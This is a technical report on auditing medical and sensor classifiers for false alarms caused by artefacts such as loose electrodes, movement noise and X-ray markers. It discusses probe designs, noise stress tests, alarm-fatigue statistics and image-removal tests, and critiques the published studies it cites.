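# Auditing safety-critical AI classifiers for spurious triggers from sensor artefacts

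## What a spurious trigger is and how to test for one

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories. Hospitals, factories and observatories run classifiers on sensor data to detect a dangerous heart rhythm, a cracked bearing or the first seconds of an earthquake. Engineers usually build them with machine learning. They collect recordings, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. A classifier's target is the condition or event it is built to detect.

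Sensors can also add features to the data that do not come from the patient or machine being monitored, for example when an electrode works loose, a cable picks up mains hum or an amplifier reaches its limit. Such a feature is called an artefact, and a short-lived one, such as a spike or a burst, is called a glitch. A spurious trigger is an input feature other than the target that makes the classifier report the target. Auditors of sensor-based systems have good reason to look for artefacts that act as spurious triggers, because ordinary accuracy tests can miss them.

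### A monitor that decides once a second

A bedside monitor might check a patient's electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, for one life-threatening rhythm. Every second, it computes a single score f(x) from a window x, the latest ten seconds of the trace. If the score exceeds a threshold t, the monitor sounds the alarm. The manufacturer chooses t, and a lower threshold catches more real events but also causes more false alarms.

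The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor reports a rhythm that is absent. It needs a unit, because a rate of 0.1% per window produces about 86 false alarms a day if the monitor checks 86,400 windows. The rate also depends on the data used to measure it. If the manufacturer measured 0.1% on clean recordings of patients lying still, that figure may not hold for patients who are moving.

### Where spurious triggers come from

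Machine-learning researchers usually write about shortcuts. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call a correlation between an input feature and the label spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. They call it a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) observes that the literature largely treats "spurious" and "shortcut" features as synonyms. "Spurious trigger" is a slightly broader term because it also covers artefacts that never occurred in the training data, and so correlated with nothing there, but can still set off the alarm.

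Suppose a technician deleted every stretch of trace with a loose electrode before training because no cardiologist could label it. Nothing in training then penalised a high score on a loose electrode, so the score there is whatever the fitted function happens to give. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, almost always give a confident answer far enough from their training data. Their units output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. An input moved far enough in one direction stays inside one piece, where the class scores generally keep growing further apart. A spike a hundred times taller than a heartbeat may be such an input. Monitors that rescale every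 window keep the spike within bounds but flatten the heartbeats around it, which also produces an input that training never covered. The mathematics does not determine which class gets the highest score, so a test is needed to find out, and the monitor may be just as confident that a spike is a normal heartbeat.

Artefacts that occurred in training can also do harm if they correlated with the label. A hospital might record its dangerous rhythms in intensive care, on one make of monitor, and its normal ones in an outpatient clinic, on another. The two makes filter the trace differently, and a classifier that picks up the difference can get most labels right without learning anything about heart rhythms. Steinmann and colleagues call such a correlation sampling-induced, meaning that it exists only in the dataset. They contrast it with world-induced correlations, which also hold outside the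 dataset but are irrelevant to the task. For example, staff handle a patient whose heart is failing, so movement artefacts might well accompany true emergencies everywhere. Recordings from more hospitals can break a sampling-induced correlation, but a world-induced one would remain in any representative sample.

A model may use the make of monitor instead of the heartbeat because training rewards correct labels, however the model arrives at them. Steinmann and colleagues say that models tend to learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn or when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Both conditions are plausible when the shortcut is a steady hum and the relevant feature is an irregular heartbeat. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a toy problem in which the true signal depends on two inputs jointly and the spurious feature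 is simpler. It finds that the spurious feature competes with the signal and eventually suppresses it. A heart monitor is very different from this toy problem, but the result suggests that a shortcut may cause missed emergencies as well as false alarms.

The output stage adds a difficulty of its own. Many classifiers choose among several classes, say normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia. Their last step, the softmax, turns raw class scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

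p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities of the three rhythms sum to one by construction, so one rhythm normally gets the highest probability even when the signal comes from a loose electrode, which is none of the three. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) calls this the closed-world assumption and notes that the model's confidence in the forced choice may be arbitrarily high. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes the alternative, open-set recognition, in which the classifier must also reject inputs that belong to no known class. A "no target" class is a partial substitute, and it helps with artefacts mainly to the extent that engineers include artefacts in it.

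The usual accuracy figure may not reveal any of this. Developers commonly split one pool of recordings at random, train on one part and test on the other. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why such a test cannot expose a shortcut. Both parts contain the same monitors, hospitals and deletions, so a classifier that relies on the make of monitor can score as well on the test part as one that relies on the heart signal. Their medical example is a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token in the X-ray image, and did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

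### The probes

An auditor therefore has to construct inputs that a random split would not include. Let n be a window of background, s be a target signal, and a be an artefact. Let P be the probability over a random choice of n, s and a. The auditor estimates each probability as the share of test inputs that score above t.

| Test | Quantity | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Noise probe | P(f(n) > t) | How often background with neither target nor known artefact raises an alarm |
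| Signal probe | P(f(n + s) > t) | How often the classifier detects a target that is present |
| Artefact probe | P(f(n + a) > t) | How often a known artefact, without a target, raises an alarm |
| Removal test | P(f(r(x)) > t), where r deletes the part of x that carries the target | Whether right answers survive without the target |
| Input search | maximum of f(n + d) over all d in a set D of allowed changes | The highest score that an allowed change can produce |

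The sign of a spurious trigger is a low alarm rate on background, a high rate on signals, and a rate on artefacts well above the background rate. If the monitor alarms on 0.1% of background windows, 95% of windows with the dangerous rhythm and 35% of windows with an electrode spike, the spike is a spurious trigger. The comparison is cleanest when the auditor scores the same background with and without the artefact, because only the artefact differs. The auditor also tests signals because a monitor that hardly ever alarms would pass the background and artefact tests. A high rate on plain background suggests instead that the threshold is too low or that the ward differs from the training data.

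An injection adds a known signal or artefact to real background, so the auditor knows the right answer in advance. The method assumes that the artefact adds to the trace, as hum does. A detached electrode instead replaces the heartbeat with a flat line, and a saturated amplifier cuts off its peaks. To test how the classifier handles these faults, the auditor has to apply them to the background or use recordings of real ones.

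This report uses examples from physics alongside safety-critical ones because many fields have few labelled recordings of real artefacts. Physicists routinely record months of background, catalogue the glitches in it and inject simulated signals, so they can publish detailed error rates. For example, *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026) describes a tool that looks for glitches in candidate gravitational-wave events, and reports that its three classifiers each identified between 95.4% and 97.9% of test glitches. It is a separate question whether these methods work on a hospital ward, where the artefacts come from restless patients.

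In the removal test, an auditor deletes the target from the inputs that contain it, for example by blanking out the heartbeats and leaving the stretches between them, or by painting over the diseased region of a medical image. If the classifier still separates these inputs from those that never held the target, it must be using some other cue. The deletion itself can be that cue, since a large hole may mean a large tumour, so the auditor should cut holes of the same shapes into target-free inputs. A positive result shows that the remaining cue is enough for a right answer, but not that it determines the classifier's answer when the target is present.

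### Searching for the worst input

The probes average over inputs that somebody thought of. An input search looks for the worst one by computer. Starting from a background window, the program computes how the score would change with each data point, moves all the points a little in the direction that raises the score, pulls the result back into D if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

d ← project onto D ( d + step size × gradient of f at n + d )

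The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists this method as projected gradient descent in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and describes it from the attacker's side, as minimising a loss. It is a white-box search, meaning it needs access to the model's internals. Black-box searches use only the model's scores, or even just its final labels, but usually need many more queries.

A successful search finds an adversarial example, which NIST defines as a modified testing sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once in use. An auditor can run the same search with no attacker in mind, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it as a worst-case diagnostic test fitted to the particular model. The EU's AI Act addresses faults and attackers separately, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to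 errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which seems to cover a loose electrode. Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties and names adversarial examples. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

The results of a search depend on D, the set of changes the program may make. If D is too broad, the program can draw the dangerous rhythm into the trace, and the alarm is then correct. Less obviously, the program can find a change that fools the monitor but that no electrode could produce. NIST describes the same problem in network security, where search methods from image recognition yield infeasible examples. D should therefore be a plausible perturbation set, which contains only changes that the real sensor and its processing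 could produce. Drawing one up takes engineering knowledge of the instrument. Even then, a hit proves that a bad input exists but not how often it occurs. A miss proves even less, because the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

### Why smooth noise is a weak test

The simplest test is to feed the monitor computer-generated random noise. An alarm should stay silent on noise, so the test is legitimate, although Geirhos and colleagues reject white noise as a test for a model trained on natural images because it has no right answer there. The test is also very easy to pass, because large excursions are extremely rare in Gaussian noise, the usual choice. At 250 samples a second, a single sample ten standard deviations from the mean would occur about once in eight trillion years, whereas a loose electrode can produce one in an afternoon. However many noise windows the auditor generates, practically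 none will resemble a glitch, so the test leaves the monitor's behaviour on glitches unexamined.

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, found this kind of gap in two traffic-sign classifiers. At least 93.9% of the images that the models classified correctly stayed correct under Gaussian noise, but robustness to a sticker on the sign was very low. They tested whether correct answers survive a disturbance, not whether empty background causes false alarms. Smooth noise is an unreliable test in both cases because it spreads a small disturbance over the whole input, while a sticker or a spike concentrates a large one.

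### From windows to alarms a day

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, 86,400 windows a day give about 86 false alarms, or one every 17 minutes. If 1% of windows contain an artefact and 35% of those score above the threshold (both figures are assumptions), those 864 windows add about 302 false alarms, more than three quarters of the total. Halving the false-alarm rate on clean background would spare nurses 43 alarms a day, while halving the share of artefacts that trigger would spare them 151. These figures count every window separately, but one spike appears in ten successive ten-second windows, so a monitor that merges consecutive alarms would sound less often.

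Suppose the hospital will accept at most one false alarm a day, and the auditor wants to demonstrate it by running the monitor on target-free data and hearing nothing. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for drug trials in which no patient suffers harm. If each of N independent cases has probability π of going wrong, the chance that none does is (1 − π)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives the highest rate still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

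π = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3/N approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the rule to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons for N above 30. One alarm a day is a rate of 1/86,400 per window, so the test needs 3 × 86,400 = 259,200 windows without an alarm (about 258,830 by the exact formula). If one alarm sounds during the test, the limit rises to roughly 4.7/N and the auditor needs about 410,000 windows.

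Three days of recording contain 259,200 windows, but the rule applies to independent cases, and neighbouring windows of this monitor share nine of their ten seconds. *Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend* (2026) points out that overlapping windows depend on one another even when the underlying observations do not, because they share data. Only 25,920 windows in the three days do not overlap. On that cautious count, three days without an alarm support a limit of ten alarms a day, and a limit of one a day takes thirty days without an alarm. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, measured the effect in simulations with 75% overlap. Statistical tests that treated the windows as independent found an effect that was not there in 16.9% of cases, against 7.2% for a method that allows for the dependence, and they regard even that method as imperfectly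 calibrated. Even without overlap, thirty days of recording from one patient cover only one heart and one patch of skin. Shi and colleagues accordingly distinguish claims about new recordings from the same people from claims about new people, and pool the data differently for each.

The artefact probe avoids part of the wait. Among 259,200 ordinary windows, 1%, or 2,592, would contain an artefact. An auditor who already has 2,592 independent artefacts can inject them straight away. If none raises an alarm, then at most 1 in 864 artefacts of that sort is a trigger, again at 95% confidence. With 864 artefact windows a day, that means at most one alarm a day from artefacts. This limit applies to the kinds of artefact in the auditor's collection, occurring in the same proportions, and it depends on the 1% rate having been measured.

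## Heart and brain monitors tested with recorded artefacts

Engineers were testing heart monitors with recorded artefacts in the 1980s. Their method, the noise stress test, adds measured amounts of movement and muscle noise to clean electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Researchers now use it to test neural networks too.

### How artefacts imitate arrhythmia

Each heartbeat produces a small bump in the ECG (the P wave) when the upper chambers of the heart contract. A tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex) follows when the ventricles, the main pumping chambers, contract. A monitor finds the spikes and measures their spacing and shape. An artefact can cause a false alarm by hiding spikes or by adding waves that resemble them.

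When a patient moves, the skin stretches and its contact with the electrode shifts. This can add waves to the recording that are as large as a heartbeat and in time with the movement. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* (Boulanger, 2026) gives a dominant frequency of 1.8 to 2.2 cycles a second for walking, or 108 to 132 a minute. Ventricular tachycardia is a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) defines it as five or more ventricular beats at over 100 a minute, a range that includes the walking frequency. A filter cannot easily remove these waves, because heartbeats occupy the same frequencies. Boulanger's filter, for example, passes everything from 0.5 to 40 cycles a second.

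Muscles other than the heart produce voltages that appear on the trace as a fast, irregular ripple. This can look much like the small, irregular waves that replace the P waves in atrial fibrillation. Breathing and changes of posture move the whole trace slowly up and down. This baseline drift can tilt the ST segment, the stretch after the QRS complex that doctors check for signs of a poor blood supply to the heart, but it seldom looks like an extra beat. Mains interference is a steady oscillation at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and a narrow filter at that frequency removes most of it.

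*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* points out that a detached electrode produces a flat line in which the monitor detects no beats, just as in asystole, when the heart has stopped.

### False alarms in intensive care

The best-known figure for false alarms comes from a San Francisco hospital, where Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six kinds against all seven ECG leads and the patient's other signals, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected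 healthcare enterprise* reports that 68.7% of ventricular fibrillation alarms, which indicate a chaotic quivering of the ventricles, were correct, compared with only 3.3% of ventricular bradycardia alarms. An older study, summarised in *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, found that 86% of 2,942 intensive-care alarms of all kinds were false.

The 88.8% figure comes from conventional monitors at the San Francisco beds, so it isn't evidence about neural networks. It also includes alarms that artefacts didn't cause. Boulanger attributes false arrhythmia alarms in intensive care mainly to movement, displaced electrodes and muscle interference, but Drew and colleagues also found that some monitors miscounted small QRS complexes and others misclassified the wide beats of a pacemaker as an arrhythmia.

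Artefacts can also stop these monitors from raising arrhythmia alarms. When the signal is noisy, the monitor first displays a silent text message. If the noise continues, it suspends all arrhythmia detection, including detection of lethal rhythms, and sounds a warning.

### The noise stress test

Moody, Muldrow and Mark described the noise stress test in 1984. The recordings made for it form the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, which holds half an hour each of baseline drift, electrode movement and muscle artefact. Volunteers wore the electrodes on their limbs, in positions that picked up movement but no visible heartbeat. The recordings do not fully separate the three kinds of noise. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) repeat the original warning that electrode movement and muscle artefact are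 almost impossible to record without baseline drift.

The test goes as follows:

1. Take clean ECGs in which experts have labelled the beats or the diagnosis.
2. Cut a random stretch of the same length from the artefact recording.
3. Scale the artefact to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio and add it to the ECG.
4. Run the classifier, and count missed and false detections separately.
5. Repeat at other ratios.

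The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the ECG with that of the artefact, where power is the mean squared voltage. It is measured in decibels (dB), and the factor k that scales the artefact follows from it:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_ecg / P_artefact)

k = √( P_ecg / (P_artefact · 10^(SNR/10)) )

In the second line, P_artefact is the power before scaling. At 24 dB the added artefact has about 1/250 the power of the ECG, at 0 dB the two have equal power, and at −6 dB the artefact has four times the power of the ECG.

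Average power is a crude measure of how much artefact a test adds. A jolt lasting a tenth of a second in a ten-second window has, while it lasts, a hundred times the power of a steady ripple with the same signal-to-noise ratio, so two tests at 6 dB can differ greatly in difficulty. Artefact added to normal beats tests whether the classifier mistakes the artefact for an arrhythmia, while artefact added to an arrhythmia tests whether the classifier can still detect it. Step 4 counts these cases separately because a single accuracy figure would mix them.

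Following a device standard is poor evidence that a product has passed such a test. ANSI/AAMI EC57 is the US standard for testing and reporting the performance of heart-rhythm algorithms, and IEC 60601-2-27 is the international safety standard for ECG monitoring equipment. A research paper may cite EC57 for reasons unrelated to noise, as Boulanger does for his grouping of beats into normal and abnormal. An auditor should therefore ask a manufacturer for the missed and false detections at each noise level, rather than accept a statement that the product follows a standard. Au-Yeung and colleagues explain that another US standard, ANSI/AAMI EC13, requires an alarm to come no more than ten seconds after an arrhythmia begins.

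### Networks trained on clean recordings

Venton and colleagues ran a version of this test on convolutional networks in 2021, and knew of no earlier study that had addressed the question directly. They used 2,678 ECGs, of which 976 showed atrial fibrillation, 918 were healthy and 784 had a lowered ST segment. They filtered the recordings, added artefact at a random level between 5 and 10 dB and turned each trace into a picture. One kind of picture, the scalogram, shows which frequencies are present. The other, the attractor, shows the shape of the beats but leaves out the heart rate. They then trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to sort the pictures into the three classes.

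Venton and colleagues scored the network by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With clean data in both training and testing, F1 was 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors. With all three artefacts in both, it was 0.77 and 0.65. The larger losses occurred when a network trained on clean ECGs was tested on noisy ones. Baseline drift then lowered F1 by less than 0.04, but the other artefacts lowered it by about 0.1 for scalograms and nearly 0.2 for attractors. A network trained on noisy ECGs lost less than 0.05 on clean ones. They therefore advise developers to train on noisy data if they do not know how clean the signals will be in use.

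When the network trained on clean ECGs was tested on noisy ones, its F1 score fell most for the healthy class. This could mean that artefacts made healthy traces look diseased, but the score also falls when the network calls diseased traces healthy, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. The noise levels are uncertain too. Venton and colleagues calculated the scaling factor for the mixture of all three artefacts and used the same factor for each one alone, so the single artefacts were probably weaker than the stated 5 to 10 dB. They also added the artefacts after filtering. In a real monitor, artefacts enter at the electrode and pass through the filter, which would remove much of the drift. An auditor should therefore add artefacts before filtering.

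### Arrhythmia screening on people who move

Boulanger's February 2026 study adds an accelerometer, which measures how the wearer moves, to the ECG. His network labels each heartbeat normal or abnormal from one second of ECG and the accelerometer signal. He trained it on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients, with electrode-movement artefact from the stress-test database added at 24, 12 and 6 dB. He then tested it on 1,000 beats at each of six artefact levels and compared it with a network that used only the ECG.

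| SNR | Accuracy, ECG only | Accuracy, ECG and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 18 dB | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| 12 dB | 88.7% | 99.0% |
| 6 dB | 78.4% | 97.5% |
| 0 dB | 63.8% | 95.0% |
| −6 dB | 47.2% | 88.0% |

About 68% of the beats in the database are normal. If the test beats had the same mix, a program that always answered "normal" would have been more accurate than the ECG-only network at 0 and −6 dB. At −6 dB the network got 52.8% of the beats wrong, but only about 32% would have been abnormal. Even if it missed every abnormal beat, it must also have raised false alarms on at least 30% of the normal ones.

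The gain from the accelerometer is questionable. The patients in the database wore no accelerometer, so Boulanger simulated its signal and made it stronger as the added noise grew. In effect, the network received a much cleaner reading of the noise level than a real sensor would provide. That reading contains no information about whether a particular beat is normal, so an improvement of 41 percentage points is surprising.

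The beat counts also cast doubt on Boulanger's statement that he kept each recording entirely within the training, validation or test data. The three parts hold 76,938, 16,487 and 16,487 beats, which is 70%, 15% and 15% of the total to the nearest beat. Recordings contain different numbers of beats because heart rates differ, so a split by whole recordings is unlikely to give such exact proportions. If he split the data beat by beat, the network was trained on beats from the test patients, and its 99.69% accuracy on clean test beats is too high. His table of right and wrong answers for that test also adds up to 12,994 beats, not 16,487.

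His last test avoids both problems because it uses new people and real accelerometers. Twenty healthy volunteers rested, gestured, walked and ran. All had a normal rhythm throughout, so every report of an arrhythmia was false.

| Activity | False alarms per beat, ECG only | False alarms per beat, ECG and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Greeting | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Gesturing | 8.2% | 2.8% |
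| Walking | 13.5% | 4.8% |
| Walking after a run | 19.8% | 6.1% |
| Running | 36.2% | 10.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 0.09%, measured on clean beats from the MIT-BIH database. With the accelerometer, the rate was ten times higher on volunteers at rest and more than a hundred times higher on runners. An auditor who saw only the 0.09% figure would have been badly misled about a wearable monitor.

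Artefacts may not explain all of the rise with activity. Boulanger attributes the increase from 13.5% to 19.8% between the two walks to stronger movement. But the heart also beats faster after a run, and a network trained on hospital patients may classify a fast heartbeat as abnormal even without artefacts. Adding recorded artefacts to the same volunteers' resting ECGs would separate the two effects.

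Of the studies in this section, Boulanger's comes closest to running noise, signal and artefact probes on the same model. Resting volunteers supply the background, moving volunteers the artefacts, and MIT-BIH patients the arrhythmias. However, nobody in the data had an arrhythmia while a real accelerometer recorded them moving. The network may have learned to recognise artefacts, or it may have become less likely to report anything while the wearer moves, which would be dangerous. Either would produce the results in the right-hand column of the table.

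### Sorting 277 false seizure alarms

An auditor without a library of artefacts can start with the classifier's false alarms and look for their causes. Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011) did this in *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines*. Their detector identifies seizures in newborn babies from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Automatic detection is useful because babies often show no outward sign of a seizure, and few intensive-care units have an EEG expert on hand at all hours.

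Temko and colleagues tested a seizure detector on 267.9 hours of EEG from 17 babies, with 705 seizures, and left the artefacts in. The detector used a support vector machine, an older machine-learning method that fits a boundary between two classes. They trained it on 16 babies, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each baby. It found about 89% of seizures at one false alarm an hour, 96% at two and nearly all at four.

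At the setting of one false alarm an hour, the detector raised 277 false alarms. The researchers classified each as ordinary background, artefact or seizure-like activity, and most were background or artefact. The most common artefact was a detached electrode, followed by breathing and by staff handling the baby. In one baby, a single electrode stayed loose for over three hours and caused more than ten of the alarms. The detector filtered out mains hum, but a loose electrode also picks up slower electrical noise from the room, which the filter did not remove. The design made this problem worse, because the detector reported a seizure if any one of its eight channels showed one, and each electrode could feed several channels.

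The review also found labelling errors. About 5% of the false alarms (some 14) were short bursts of real seizure activity that the experts had not marked but recognised on a second look. An audit that counted these as spurious triggers would have penalised the detector for correct detections.

Temko and colleagues argue that the detector was responsible only for the background errors, since it had no component for rejecting artefacts, but a nurse would still have had to answer the other alarms. A more serious limit is that sorting alarms by cause gives the share of alarms that came from artefacts, but not how often an artefact sets off an alarm, which an artefact probe measures. The recordings probably contained many artefacts that set off no alarm, and without a count of those, nobody can predict what the detector would do in a unit with twice as many loose electrodes.

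### What a quality gate throws away

Temko and colleagues suggest running a separate artefact classifier before or alongside the seizure detector. Engineers call this kind of safeguard a signal-quality gate. The gate scores how trustworthy the signal is, for instance by measuring how similar successive heartbeats are, and suppresses alarms when the score is low. A gate may also use a second sensor. If the ECG indicates asystole while the blood pressure still pulses normally, the heart has not stopped.

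A gate can also suppress true alarms. In ventricular fibrillation the regular spikes disappear, so a score based on regular spikes may classify the arrhythmia as noise. Radio astronomers had the same problem with a filter that removed true detections along with false ones.

Much of the evidence on heart monitors comes from one competition, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge of 2015. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* counts 28 papers on avoiding false arrhythmia alarms, 20 of which came from the challenge. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from bedside monitors, had experts label them true or false, and kept 500 hidden for testing. Contestants received the signals from the five minutes before each alarm. The scoring rule counts a lost true alarm as five errors:

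score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 · FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the number of false alarms suppressed, FP the number of false alarms kept, and FN the number of true alarms lost. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compared eight methods on the hidden alarms in *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* (2022). The table shows results for five of them and for the method of Au-Yeung and colleagues, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) whose inputs included signal-quality scores.

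| Method | True alarms kept | False alarms suppressed | True ventricular tachycardia alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 66% | 77% | 21% |
| Convolutional network | 66% | 80% | 15% |
| ResNet | 83% | 66% | 56% |
| Hand-written rules | 93% | 87% | 82% |
| Network combined with rules (Zhou and colleagues) | 96% | 86% | 91% |
| Random forest (Au-Yeung and colleagues) | 95% | 85% | 88% |

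The plain networks wrongly dismissed between a sixth and a third of the true alarms. They were trained on only 750 examples, and hand-written medical rules did much better. Zhou and colleagues fed the output of such rules into their network, which raised its score from 60.35 to 78.90. They then trained the network to compare the seconds before the alarm with an earlier stretch from the same patient, which raised the score to 84.47.

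The method with the best overall score kept only 78% of the true alarms for ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest rhythm. The percentages and scores imply that the hidden set contained nine such alarms, so this method discarded two of them. The simplest network discarded all nine. Nine cases are too few to rank the methods or to show that any of these gates is safe.

The random forest's 95% has a different weakness, because it came from a second run on the same hidden alarms. In the first run, the method kept 92% of the true alarms and did badly on bradycardia, a slow heartbeat. Au-Yeung and colleagues then changed how they handled bradycardia and ran it again. Since they made that change after seeing the first result, the second result is not independent, and the 92% is the safer figure.

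Of the 12,671 alarms that Drew and colleagues checked, about 1,419 were true and 11,252 false. A gate that kept 96% of the true alarms and suppressed 86% of the false ones would leave nurses with 1,362 true alarms and 1,575 false ones. Nearly half of the alarms would then be true, compared with one in nine before. However, the gate would also suppress 57 true alarms in a month, or almost two a day across the 77 beds. These estimates assume that the rates from the challenge carry over to another hospital and a slightly different set of alarm types.

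Not every lost alarm would harm a patient. Drew and colleagues found that 93% of their 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms came from episodes too short to need treatment. The challenge score does not distinguish these alarms from the remaining dozen or so, whose loss could harm a patient.

Ventricular tachycardia is hard to confirm from blood pressure because the heart may keep pumping during it. Drew and colleagues note in their checking protocol that slow ventricular tachycardia lowers the pressure less. Au-Yeung and colleagues describe an earlier pressure check that suppressed 59.7% of false alarms. It also suppressed 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms, but no true alarms of any other kind.

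Classifiers can suppress far fewer true alarms if they wait for more signal. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the challenge winners suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With another 30 seconds of signal, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. But a gate that holds back an alarm for 30 seconds would break the ten-second limit in EC13, and a patient whose heart has stopped needs treatment sooner than that.

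A second sensor also has its own artefacts. Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues (2025), in *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals*, reviewed 73 papers on artefacts in blood-pressure signals, whose causes include faulty catheters and patient movement. They could not identify a leading method, because the studies were small and varied and few checked their results on outside data. A patient who thrashes about may disturb the ECG and the pressure line together, leaving the gate with no independent signal to check the ECG against when the ECG is least reliable. Bergmann and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on simulated artefacts in real signals, because these do not represent true pressure recordings. This is a reasonable objection to injecting artefacts in general, and using recorded artefacts answers part of it.

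Boulanger also proposes a gate for his wearable monitor. At its average false-alarm rate of 4.7% per beat, the monitor would raise about 4,700 false alarms in a day of 100,000 heartbeats. He would mute all but life-threatening alerts during vigorous movement, require three to five abnormal beats in a row, and collect minor findings into hourly or daily summaries. He expects this to leave fewer than 50 alarms a day and catch more than 95% of sustained arrhythmias, but he did not test the combined scheme. A test would have to include arrhythmias that occur during movement. Few patients will have one while being recorded on a treadmill, so an auditor would probably start with recorded arrhythmias, add recorded movement artefact and the accelerometer signal from the same moments, and count how many true alarms the gate suppresses.

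## Medical images tested with the disease region removed

In a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, the disease lies in a known part of the picture, and many artefacts lie outside it. An auditor can so black out the lungs or the mole and check whether a classifier still gives the right diagnosis. In 2020 this test suggested that many published COVID-19 classifiers could have scored well by recognising where an X-ray came from.

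### How markers and ink come to predict a disease

An X-ray contains many clues to where and how it was taken. The radiographer puts a laterality marker, a letter L or R, beside the patient to show which side is which, and the style of the letter varies between hospitals. The scanner, the exposure and the processing software affect brightness, contrast and sharpness. The direction of the beam also varies. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam passes from back to front. Staff often X-ray bedridden patients from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

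These features can predict the label if developers take images of sick and healthy patients from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many developers did this early in the pandemic. The developers took COVID-19 images from a public collection, assembled largely from figures in scientific papers, and images of healthy patients from older hospital archives. Any consistent difference between the two sources then separated the sick from the healthy perfectly. The Allen School (2021), the three researchers' department at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding and explains that the usual methods for weakening a spurious correlation fail when the correlation is perfect.

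*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes a group that combined 50 COVID-19 images with 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays and reported 98% accuracy. A program that could only tell adults from children would probably have been about as accurate.

Medical care can also link an image's background to the diagnosis. A doctor who finds a mole worrying may photograph it beside a ruler, and a surgeon may outline it in violet ink before cutting it out. Rulers and ink then appear more often beside melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, than beside harmless moles. Collecting photographs from more hospitals would probably not remove this correlation, because surgeons elsewhere also mark moles before removing them.

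### Two versions of the removal test

The auditor first covers the same region in every image x, healthy or diseased, to produce a covered image r(x). The auditor can then train a new classifier g on some covered images and test it on others, or feed covered images to the developer's existing classifier f, which was trained on whole images.

| Version | What the auditor scores | What a result above chance means |
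|---|---|---|
| Retraining | g(r(x)) | The dataset leaks the label outside the disease region |
| Re-running | f(r(x)) | This model uses something outside the disease region |

A leak in the dataset doesn't prove that f uses the leak, because f may rely on the lungs instead if they are more informative. Retraining is therefore most useful before anyone builds a product from the data. A hospital checking a finished product needs the second version of the test.

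Researchers usually report the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance performance gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the class sizes. Accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset had 408 COVID-19 images and 112,120 others, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.6% of the time.

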